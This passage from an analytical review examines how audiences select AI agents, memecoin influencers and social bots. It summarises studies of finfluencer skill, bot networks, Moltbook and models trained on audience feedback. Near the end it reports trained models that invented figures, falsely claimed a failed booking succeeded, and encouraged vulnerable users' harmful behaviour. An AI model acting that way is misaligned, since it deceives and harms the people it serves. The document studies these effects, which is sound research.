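The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of people who saw no download counts. They also varied how prominent the counts were. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the counts beside them. In the second, the songs appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top.

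Visible counts made downloads more unequal, and sorting the songs by popularity made them more unequal still. The winners also became harder to predict. "Lockdown", by the band 52 Metro, ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some influence, as the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well.

Salganik and Watts later tested faked popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray*, with 12,207 participants. They first let people download songs, then inverted the download counts in some worlds so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people in the inverted worlds downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the misleading rankings put them off the site.

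Memecoins are more vulnerable to fake popularity than songs. A listener can find out in three minutes whether they enjoy a song, whatever other people think, but someone who buys a token to resell has no such independent test. The best songs recovered because listeners could still hear that they were good. A good agent's token would recover in the same way only if buyers had a reason to pay for good work.

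### Why a bad strategy can spread by word of mouth

Salganik and colleagues' participants saw every download. Investors usually hear about the results that other investors choose to mention. Han, Hirshleifer and Walden (2022) modelled the consequences in *Social Transmission Bias and Investor Behavior*. When two investors with different strategies meet, one may tell the other how his strategy has done, and the listener may then adopt it. Two functions describe what happens after the sender earns a return *R*:

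chance that the sender talks: *s*(*R*) = *βR* + *γ*

chance that the listener converts: *r*(*R*) = *aR*² + *bR* + *c*

In the sending function, *γ* is the chance of mentioning a strategy that broke even, and *β* measures how much more readily people report gains than losses. In the receiving function, *c* is the chance that a listener adopts a strategy that broke even. The *b* term makes listeners favour strategies with higher returns. The *a* term makes extreme returns more persuasive because people notice them. This term squares the return, so even a large loss has some appeal.

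A strategy spreads according to the average of *s*(*R*) × *r*(*R*), which multiplies out to:

*aβR*³ + (*aγ* + *bβ*)*R*² + (*bγ* + *cβ*)*R* + *cγ*

The average return matters, but so do the average squared return and the average cubed return. Both are high for a strategy that occasionally produces a very large return.

Take a steady strategy that always earns 2% and a risky one that earns 50% one time in ten and otherwise loses 5%. The risky strategy averages only 0.5%, and someone who kept reinvesting everything in it would probably lose money in the long run. Putting both into the formula shows that the risky strategy spreads at the steady one's expense if

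0.0124*aβ* + 0.0269(*aγ* + *bβ*) > 0.015(*bγ* + *cβ*)

The left-hand side is the advantage of having large gains to talk about, and the right-hand side is the penalty for earning 1.5 percentage points less on average. The table gives the chance that a meeting produces a convert, using invented values with *γ* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1 throughout.

| Assumptions | *β* | *b* | *a* | Steady strategy | Risky strategy |
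|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders report gains and losses alike, listeners prefer higher returns | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.12% | 3.03% |
| Senders favour gains, listeners ignore the size of the return | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.20% | 3.05% |
| Senders favour gains, listeners prefer higher returns | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.33% | 3.63% |
| Senders are unbiased, listeners notice extremes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.01% | 3.82% |
| Senders favour gains, listeners prefer higher returns and notice extremes | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.34% | 5.68% |

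Selective reporting isn't enough by itself to make the worse strategy spread. In the second row, senders talk more about their gains, but listeners don't care how large the gains were, so the steady strategy still wins. In the third row, senders mention their successes and listeners like high returns. Neither habit is very foolish, yet the worse strategy spreads. With these values, this happens whenever *β* is above about 0.23. If listeners are drawn to extremes, the worse strategy can spread even when senders are unbiased.

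In the last row, the risky strategy gains about 70% more converts per meeting. If everyone heard from one random person each period and investors' results were independent, the strategy would grow from 10% of the population to half in about 94 periods.

People who hold the same token win and lose together, so their results aren't independent. The risky strategy would therefore lose a few followers in most periods and gain many in a good one. At any given level of popularity, it gains about as many followers in one good period as it loses in 30 bad ones. An observer who checked after a good period would see a fast-growing crowd with a recent gain of 50%.

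The market commentator aixbt had a similar record, with most of its average return coming from a minority of its picks. Its followers almost certainly noticed the large winners, and that would have helped the agent spread whether or not it had any skill.

Han and colleagues assume that listeners take what they hear at face value. Listeners could correct for missing reports of losses if they remembered that losers tend to keep quiet, and they wouldn't need to if they could look up a complete trading record. The model therefore applies best to audiences that are new to a market or in a hurry, as many memecoin buyers are.

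### Do followers find the skilled influencers?

The largest test concerns human stock-pickers. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, studied 72 million posts on StockTwits, a social network for investors. For each of 29,475 accounts, they measured how the stocks it mentioned performed over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for market movements and company type. An account scored well if stocks rose after its positive posts and fell after its negative ones.

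These scores are very noisy. The median account scored −0.37% a month, with a standard error of 2.86 percentage points. With this much noise, an account with a real advantage of 1.5% a month would need a record about 15 times as long for that advantage to be two standard errors above zero. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore estimated how skill was distributed across the whole population, after removing the spread expected from luck.

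| Type of account | Share of accounts | Average monthly return from following it, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | up to +2.6% |
| Unskilled | 17% | 0 |
| "Antiskilled" | 55% | −2.3% |

An antiskilled account is wrong so consistently that a follower would do better by betting against it. These accounts tended to chase recent price rises, while skilled accounts were more likely to go against recent prices, news and the mood on the site. The estimated share of accounts in each group is more reliable than the label on any particular account. Fewer than 3% of accounts were unambiguously skilled.

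Skilled accounts had fewer followers than the others, when they should have had more if followers could spot skill. They also posted less often and less positively. An account that posted ten times as often as another was 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled, and one whose share of positive posts was 50 percentage points higher was about 3 points less likely. These differences are small, so an investor could use them to improve the odds of choosing well but would still often be wrong.

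Most of these accounts had little influence. The median had ten followers, although the average was above 1,000 because a few had hundreds of thousands. Popularity may also have caused some of the apparent antiskill. The score counted returns from the day after a post, so if followers bought at once and pushed the price up, it would miss the rise and include the later fall. This could affect an account with 400,000 followers that recommends small companies, but not one with ten followers.

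The site's design may also matter. Kakhbod and colleagues cite estimates that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, which has editors, and about 94% of professional analysts have some skill at predicting returns. They conclude that platforms that select their contributors have more informative content, but another study they cite found that StockTwits users did better than Seeking Alpha's.

#### Crypto influencers

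Evidence from the crypto market is closer to the case of agents' tokens. Merkley, Pacelli, Piorkowski and Williams examined about 36,000 tweets from the two years to December 2022 in which 180 prominent crypto influencers mentioned any of more than 1,600 crypto assets. The Kelley School of Business, where three of the researchers worked, reports most of the results below. The 90-day figure comes from *Crypto Influencers Give Poor Investment Advice and the SEC Is Taking Notice* (2023), which one of the four wrote for ProMarket.

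| Time after the tweet | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1 day | +1.83% |
| 2 days | +1.57% |
| 10 days | −2.24% |
| 30 days | −6.53% |
| 90 days | −18.90% |

An influencer's tweet therefore benefited anyone who already owned the asset and could sell quickly. Small, little-known tokens are the most similar to an agent's token, and buying them on the day of the tweet and holding for 30 days lost 7.9%. Crypto prices fell heavily in 2022, so the wider market may have contributed to the losses over longer holding periods. The market's fall doesn't so easily explain why prices rose first, or why the results depended on who tweeted.

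About 58% of the influencers described themselves as experts. Returns were worse after these experts' tweets than after other influencers' tweets, and worse still if the expert had many followers. Claimed expertise and a large following, which a learner might sensibly use as cues, therefore pointed towards worse advice. The pattern would fit a pump and dump, as the researchers note, but it would also fit influencers who sincerely believed that prices only go up.

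#### Later studies

Papies and Jacobsen studied 231 YouTube channels and about 46,000 videos from 2016 to 2022, covering stocks, crypto, funds and commodities. They used a language model to separate real recommendations from remarks such as wishing one had bought Apple 20 years ago. The median portfolio, with each asset bought the day after it was recommended and held for a year, did 43 percentage points worse than the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The recommended assets had usually beaten the market before the video and lagged it afterwards. UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* reports these findings from Papies's 2026 talk.

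Neither subscriber count, average views nor verified status predicted which channels gave better advice. On StockTwits, popular accounts were worse, so a large audience was not a sign of skill in either case. Only a focus on crypto predicted higher returns, which seems to conflict with Merkley and colleagues. However, a few enormous winners produced that advantage, and crypto portfolios also suffered severe falls. An average over a few years of crypto prices can depend heavily on whether it includes one or two such winners.

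Edison Group's *Finfluencers* describes another study, *VideoConviction* (2025), which looked at how confidently influencers presented their stock picks. Confidence had little connection with the picks' later performance, and betting against the picks beat the S&P 500 by 6.8% a year.

Vaibhav Lalwani, by contrast, studied more than 31,000 videos from 38 Indian YouTube channels, published from 2017 to 2024, and found that stocks the channels recommended more often had higher returns over the following month. Verdickt, a finance professor who summarised the study in a column for *Investment Officer*, doubts that this shows skill. An influencer with real insight should also be able to identify bad stocks, but positive recommendations predicted returns much better than negative ones. This suggests that followers' buying pushed the prices up.

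These results could all be true if an influencer's audience raises the price for a while and then stops buying. How long that takes probably varies with the market. In crypto, the gain had begun to disappear within days, while among Indian stocks it may have lasted a month. How long the gain lasts determines whether a trader's picks are any use to someone who copies them. An operator who chooses which agents to copy based on a brief peak in price would ignore the later fall.

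### How influencers earn money

An influencer who sells advertising earns more by reaching more people. Suppose a project pays an influencer $2,000 to promote its token to 100,000 followers. The influencer keeps the $2,000 whether the token doubles or collapses, and can charge $4,000 after gaining another 100,000. A fund manager who receives a tenth of clients' profits earns nothing if they lose money. The manager therefore has a reason to turn down a bad investment, but the influencer has one only if bad recommendations eventually drive followers away.

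Some influencers also own the tokens they promote. They profit if they can sell during the first day's rise, so they benefit most from recommendations that many people act on immediately. In 2022, Fortune described allegations by ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, that a YouTuber with nearly 500,000 subscribers had received early access to tokens he was promoting.

Followers often can't tell whether a post is paid for. In September 2025, ZachXBT published a price list from a project that had approached more than 200 crypto influencers. Fees ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars per post. ForkLog reports that, by his count, about 160 accepted and fewer than five marked their posts as advertising. This is one leaked list from one investigator, but regulators have found similar cases. ProMarket reports that Kim Kardashian paid $1.26 million to settle a charge of hiding a payment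 for promoting the token EthereumMax.

General warnings to followers are rare too. Ghadafi and Andriotis (2026), in *UK Finfluencers on TikTok*, searched the descriptions, hashtags and available transcripts of 13,215 videos by 71 British financial influencers. They found an explicit disclaimer, such as "not financial advice", in only 171 videos (1.3%). A follow-up from October 2025 to March 2026 found disclaimers in 1.5% of the videos about finance. The search could not detect warnings that appeared only on screen.

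Ghadafi and Andriotis found no consistent relationship between disclaimers and the number of comments a video received. In most months, though, they compared only a handful of videos with disclaimers against hundreds without. The data therefore can't show whether audiences punish influencers for being honest about risk, but they give influencers no obvious reason to be more honest.

Reputation could still favour honest advisers over a longer period. Kropiunig, Kremer and Haslhofer (2026) interviewed 13 crypto influencers for *Credibility Matters*, and many said they had become choosier about sponsorships over time. One said he accepted a sponsor only if he would have recommended the project anyway, because otherwise "it undermines everything I've built". Several had rules against promoting anything they wouldn't buy themselves.

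This suggests that influencers with large audiences have something to lose, but it is weak evidence that credibility made them successful. Most of the 13 were well established, and influencers who had made their money through bad promotions may not have agreed to an interview. The interviewees also had reason to present themselves well. One said his main motive was "Educating people that they have to invest, otherwise they will be broke", a lesson his followers may have trouble distinguishing from a promotion.

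### What kinds of posts spread

Positive posts seem to get more engagement in some settings. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a study of Twitter by Ferrara and Yang (2015), in which positive posts received more likes, retweets and replies. But *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analysed thousands of headline experiments by the website Upworthy and found that negative words increased clicks. People may click more on bad news but prefer to share good news. Investors who already own an asset have an extra reason to share good news about it.

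The effect of moral-emotional language, such as calling opponents disgusting or evil, is more disputed. Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, found that each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets in political discussions. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) applied the same method to other sets of tweets and found the relationship in some but not others. The method also produced an apparent "contagion" of the letters X, Y and Z, which have no plausible effect on sharing. Brady and Van Bavel have since argued from more data that the effect exists but is smaller.

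The best-known evidence on falsehood comes from *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that people were 70% more likely to retweet false ones. Its main sample contained only stories that fact-checking organisations had investigated, so the true stories in it may be unusual. *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) reanalysed the data and found that the differences in how true and false stories spread largely disappeared when it compared only stories that had reached the same number of people. False stories still tended to reach more people, so they may simply have been more contagious, perhaps because they were more surprising.

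None of this research shows that a post spreads because it is false. But a writer who invents stories can make them as surprising as they like, without waiting for something surprising to happen. An agent that needs attention every day would therefore have an incentive to exaggerate, even if its audience slightly preferred the truth.

### From influencers to agents

The biases in these studies are those of audiences, so they should also affect agents that seek human followers. Like influencers' followers, an agent's readers see popularity counts and hear more about winners than losers. The agent also earns money much as influencers do, since trading fees are closer to payment for reach than for accuracy.

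The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. The influencers Merkley and colleagues studied mostly discussed existing assets, and a rise of 1.83% in a day would do little to help a new token graduate. An agent that promotes its own token might have a much larger effect on the price, or might convince nobody because it so obviously stands to profit.

Agents also differ from influencers in that operators can duplicate them. StockTwits users chose whom to follow, but nobody duplicated popular accounts and closed unpopular ones. An operator who uses token price to decide which agents to copy has the same difficulty telling skill from luck as other learners who copy the successful. If operators discuss their agents with each other, they may also report their successes more readily than their failures.

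Agents make it easier to fake success. Someone could start 64 agents and have half predict that Bitcoin will rise tomorrow and half that it will fall. If the operator shut down the agents that were wrong and split the rest the same way each day, one agent would remain after six days, with all six of its predictions correct. A human influencer would find it hard to maintain 64 public identities. An agent with a ruined reputation can also return under a new name the same afternoon, so the risk of losing an audience, which Kropiunig and colleagues' interviewees feared, may restrain it less.

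However, an agent's record can be easier to check. If it trades from a public wallet, anyone can count its losses as well as its gains, whereas Han and colleagues' model depends on losses going unmentioned. This would help only if buyers looked, and StockTwits users mostly ignored the useful clues they had about skill. Luck also has an unusually large effect on price predictions, so an audience that can't recognise a good stock-picker after a hundred predictions might still recognise a good programmer after running one piece of code.

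## Which traits keep automated accounts going on social media?

An agent that depends on followers needs a social media account, which the company that runs the site can close. Operators of automated accounts, or bots, have dealt with this problem for years, mostly without tokens. Their bots must avoid removal while reaching enough people to be worth running. Operators keep and copy the accounts that do both, so a network of bots can be treated as a population under selection.

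A program can write another thousand posts for very little money, so posting in volume pays even if hardly anyone responds. But a busy account is easier to notice. Suppose a quiet account posts 20 times a day and has a 1% chance of removal each day, while a busy one posts 200 times and has a 20% chance. On average, the quiet account lasts 100 days and publishes 2,000 posts, and the busy one lasts five days and publishes 1,000. If new accounts are free, the operator still earns more by running busy accounts and replacing them as they are removed. Quiet accounts become more profitable once a new account costs more than about 950 posts earn. An account with 50,000 followers is expensive to replace, so an agent that depends on its audience for income has more reason to be cautious than one that runs disposable spam accounts.

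Automated accounts are less likely to be removed if they resemble ordinary users, since companies and readers look for behaviour that ordinary users don't show. Coordination also helps accounts survive when one person controls many of them. Someone who owns a thousand accounts can use some only to follow and praise the others. Those accounts earn nothing themselves, but the owner will keep them if they help the rest, so selection acts more on whole networks than on single accounts.

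### A network caught by accident

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text written by ChatGPT. The accounts posted mainly about cryptocurrency and promoted three websites that copied articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The accounts probably followed fixed rules for when to post or reply and used ChatGPT only to write the text, so they were not language model agents in the full sense.

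The fox8 accounts looked fairly ordinary individually. Most were over seven years old, many posted stolen selfies, and only about 3% of their posts linked to the three websites. Botometer, a bot detector trained before ChatGPT's release, rated almost all of them as human. Their coordination was easier to see. Each account followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation. In a normal community, a few people have many followers and most have few. Pairs of fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as pairs in a comparison group of people who had discussed AI.

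It's unclear whether the fox8 network achieved anything. Its accounts had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of which were other accounts in the network, and Yang and Menczer don't report how many people visited the websites.

Yang and Menczer found the fox8 network by searching for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when it refused a request. Most accounts that posted it probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but some were bots that had published refusals by mistake. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" because other operators may be more careful.

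Bot studies have survivorship bias in reverse, because researchers see the bots that failed to stay hidden. If there were 1,000 careless bots and 9,000 careful ones, and researchers caught half of the careless bots and 1% of the careful ones, their sample would contain 500 careless bots and 90 careful ones. Careless bots would make up about 85% of the sample but only 10% of the population. The dense mutual following in the fox8 botnet could therefore be a trait that helps networks survive or a mistake that more careful networks avoid.

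*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite bias. It examined 3,389 bots that users had rated by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". Each bot needed at least ten ratings to be included, so the sample consists mainly of open, long-lived and helpful bots. The number of active bots began to fall in early 2022, over a year before Reddit started charging for the access that many bots relied on, but none of the 18 types identified in the study died out. The main exception to the decline was AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation bot. It is now about ten times as active as all the others combined, which shows that useful bots can last, at least when the platform's owner wants them.

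### How common are language model bots?

In July 2026, X (formerly Twitter) removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). A month later, TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had identified 200,000 connected accounts, 200 of which posted content against AI. These figures count only the bots that X caught, so more removals could mean that there are more bots or that X has become better at finding them.

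Automated accounts are hard to identify with detection software. When Yang and Menczer ran their best detector on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it labelled 815 (41%) as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. The fall in recognised bots on Reddit is also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues note that users may no longer recognise automated accounts that write well.

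No reliable estimate seems to exist for 2025 or 2026 of how much activity on any large human network comes from language model bots, or how much they affect what people there believe or buy. Laboratory studies, including work by Hackenburg and colleagues, show that models can persuade people in conversation. A bot's reply under a stranger's post may have much less effect, since most people will scroll past it.

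### Who was behind Moltbook's agents?

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, offers much more data. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. A small minority produced most of the activity, as on human networks. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covered the first 12 days, when most accounts posted fewer than ten times and the most prolific posted up to about 5,000 times. Creating and trading tokens were among the main topics. Posts in the crypto communities received more comments than usual, but largely because of spam and self-advertising.

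Moltbook was supposed to admit only agents, but people could easily post through them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, tried to use the timing of posts to tell which agents were acting on their own. OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents, wakes an agent at regular intervals, which on Moltbook were at least four hours, but a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give a score above 1. Li classified agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

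Five days after the first version of the study, Li released a revision with more data and a stricter minimum number of posts:

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Comments | 405,707 | 447,043 |
| Agents with enough posts to classify | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

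A security breach that took Moltbook offline created a natural experiment. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the methods section are about 68 hours apart. The site reset every agent's login credentials, so operators had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first, because their operators were paying attention.

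The revised version also reports that regularly timed agents resumed before human operators did, and it classifies almost 48% of the accounts active from 3 to 6 February as autonomous. In the first version, irregular accounts posted more promotional material and more often had owners with no Twitter followers, but neither pattern held in the larger dataset. An agent that posted at completely random times would score about 1, so irregular timing doesn't prove that a person intervened, and the percentages are best read as rough guesses.

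#### The viral episodes

Li traced six themes that made Moltbook famous: claims of consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism, manifestos against humanity, crypto promotion, secret languages, and agents' talk of "my human". None clearly began with an autonomous agent. Three began with accounts that posted at irregular times, and one with an account whose timing fell in the unclear range. The accounts that started the other two had posted too little to classify. Moltbook's instructions to agents had suggested the "my human" theme.

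This is weaker evidence of human authorship than it seems, because four accounts picked at random from those classified in the revised version would have about an even chance of including no autonomous ones. But there are other reasons to doubt that the agents wrote the posts themselves. About 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have, and the security flaw let people post as any agent. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

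The confusion matters for tokens too. Li mentions a memecoin, presumably MOLT, that rose 1,800% on the idea that machines had become conscious. Its buyers may have been reacting to posts that people had written or arranged. If so, they were rewarding a human skill that an operator couldn't reproduce by copying the prompt of a famous Moltbook agent, much as a copy of Truth Terminal would have lacked Ayrey's editing.

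It is unclear whether human involvement made posts more popular. In the first version of the study, discussions started by autonomous agents attracted slightly more comments than those started by human-influenced agents, with an average of 24.8 against 21.8. In the revision, discussions started by human-influenced agents attracted many more, with 24.3 against 14.7.

#### Volume without limits

At first, Moltbook had no limit on how often an account could post. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of the comments in Li's first dataset, almost entirely on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They reached new posts in about 12 minutes on average, while other commenters took 2.4 hours. Li infers that one operator controlled all four accounts, though the comments were varied enough that there may have been more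 than one operator.

Their share of comments then fell to 0.5%. The abstract of the revised version attributes the drop to intervention by the platform, but the operator may just have stopped after flooding the site for one day. Another account wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours that same day, so this success in volume was easy to repeat. But Li doesn't show that the comments persuaded anyone or connect them with the price of a token.

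The shutdown also seems to have changed which operators took part. Promotional posts rose from 20% of all posts before the shutdown to 28% just after it. Reconnecting an agent took some effort, and people with something to sell had more reason to do it. Of 629 agents that Li had first classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later period. Many were probably experiments their operators had abandoned. An agent's survival can therefore depend on whether its operator still has a reason to run it, even when nobody is trying to remove it.

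### Platform rules as part of the environment

X has changed its rules for bots several times in 2026. In February, it began blocking automated replies sent through its official API unless the author of the original post had mentioned or quoted the replying account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). X's *Automation rules*, updated in April, require written approval for any bot that replies using AI, and forbid automated likes and duplicate accounts. X's *Developer Guidelines* require bots to carry a label, name their operator and link to an account that a person manages.

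The February rule favours agents that get people to mention them, which an agent could do by answering questions well or by starting arguments. Spore.fun's original agent averaged roughly 140 replies a day in early 2025. Under the new rule, X would block any of those replies that went to people who hadn't mentioned or quoted it. The same prompt could therefore do well one year and badly the next, even if buyers' tastes stayed the same.

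Rules also have side effects if companies can't enforce them reliably. Suppose an unlabelled bot reaches twice as many people a day as a labelled one. Hiding the label then increases the bot's total reach unless it shortens the account's life by half or more. The stronger the enforcement, the more it favours honest labels. Enforcement can also hit the wrong accounts. In May, PiunikaWeb (2026) described complaints from users whom X had flagged for automated activity, one of whom thought X was flagging very active accounts. If so, the system was partly selecting against activity, whether the account was run by a person or a bot.

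Operators adapt to enforcement, and X then responds. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes 24 hours in July when X posted live updates on how AI spam was changing and how the company was countering it. X can also reduce what an account earns without removing the account. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X began using its own AI, Grok, that month to drop accounts from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement. An agent that earns from token fees would lose little from this penalty.

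Accounts can also pay to avoid some posting limits. In May, X cut the daily maximum for unverified accounts from 2,400 posts to 50 original posts and 200 replies. X says such limits reduce the strain on its systems, while Social Media Today interpreted the change as a measure against bots and spam. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* notes that users can avoid the cap by paying for verification. An agent whose token already earns fees can easily afford that, but a new agent with no buyers may not be able to. The cap could therefore favor agents that have already attracted money, whatever they did to attract it.

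## What changes in a language model optimised for an audience?

An operator could train the underlying model on whatever its audience rewarded, instead of copying agents that do well. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to do this using a token's price as the reward. But since 2024, researchers have trained language models, or had agents rewrite their own instructions, to win over simulated shoppers, voters, readers, users and clients. None of these laboratory experiments involved tokens, and in most the audience was a language model.

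### Training on the audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

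The audience consisted of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each had a short biography, and some were from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each training source, the model wrote two messages, reasoning privately before each one. Every character read both messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one.

El and Zou turned these choices into training in two ways:

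- Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message that most characters chose, together with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other. The model's parameters are then adjusted to make the kept text more likely.
- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each character wrote about the two messages. A comment that praises one detail of a pitch can teach more than a bare vote.

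The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on the test sources, where 50% would mean no improvement.

| Contests won against the untrained model | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

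GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the messages for five kinds of problem. The next table gives the share of messages with each problem and the change relative to the untrained model.

| Problem | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
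| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
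| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

Most of the rates rose, but relative changes can make small differences look large. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. The 189% rise in its social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is less likely to be chance. Llama's social media disinformation fell while its posts became more popular.

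The headline figures in the abstract also mix different models and training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported beside it comes from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model.

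"Disinformation" here means any number that was not in the source. The check flagged a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78, but it would miss an invented story that contained no numbers.

#### Did the falsehoods win the contests?

Falsehoods can explain only a small part of the trained models' success. Text feedback added invented numbers to about 3.1% of Qwen's posts. Even if each of those posts went from an even chance of winning to a certain win because of the false number, that would add only about 1.6 percentage points to Qwen's win rate, which rose by 7.5 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style.

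Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches apparently increased with almost no gain in sales. In Lande and Arnold's terms, falsehood looks more like a correlated trait than the main target of selection.

Some of the changes might have nothing to do with the audience. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Comparing them with a model trained on randomly picked messages, as in the neutral version of Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, would have shown how much training changes a model regardless of what the audience prefers.

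El and Zou repeated everything with a second audience, whose members were defined only by age, sex, education level, income and whether they lived in the city or the country. The trained models mostly won by at least as much as before. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%. But disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. Social media disinformation rose by an average of 9%, compared with 71% for the first audience.

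The repetition also shows how much the rates can vary by chance. The untrained models had no information about the audience, so their rates should have been about the same both times. But the untrained Qwen's rate of social media disinformation rose from 1.66% to 2.70%, and Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.86%. Llama's apparent improvement after training is not much larger than the difference between its two untrained rates.

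#### The test with people

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. They showed participants two pitches for each of 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks made 925 choices and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of them (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred it in 55.9% of contests.

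This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but the reported p-value of about 0.00016 overstates its strength. The calculation assumes that all 925 choices were independent, but each participant made about 24 of them, and 19 people judged each product.

The trained model's lead in votes is not evidence that people rewarded deception. At the model's misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been misleading. Even if all 19 people had chosen that pitch, it would account for only 9 or 10 of the roughly 57 votes the model received beyond an even split.

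### Exploiting a small part of the audience

An average over an audience can hide what happens to its most vulnerable members. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, before El and Zou. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they adjusted the model towards well-rated responses and away from badly rated ones, then collected new ratings for the updated model.

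They set up four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

| Conversation | How a bad response could earn a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks through a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs | The user wants approval | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails | The user can't see the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
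| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user enjoys it at first and rates later messages well | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | The user likes agreement | To agree with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by limiting this vulnerability to users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice.

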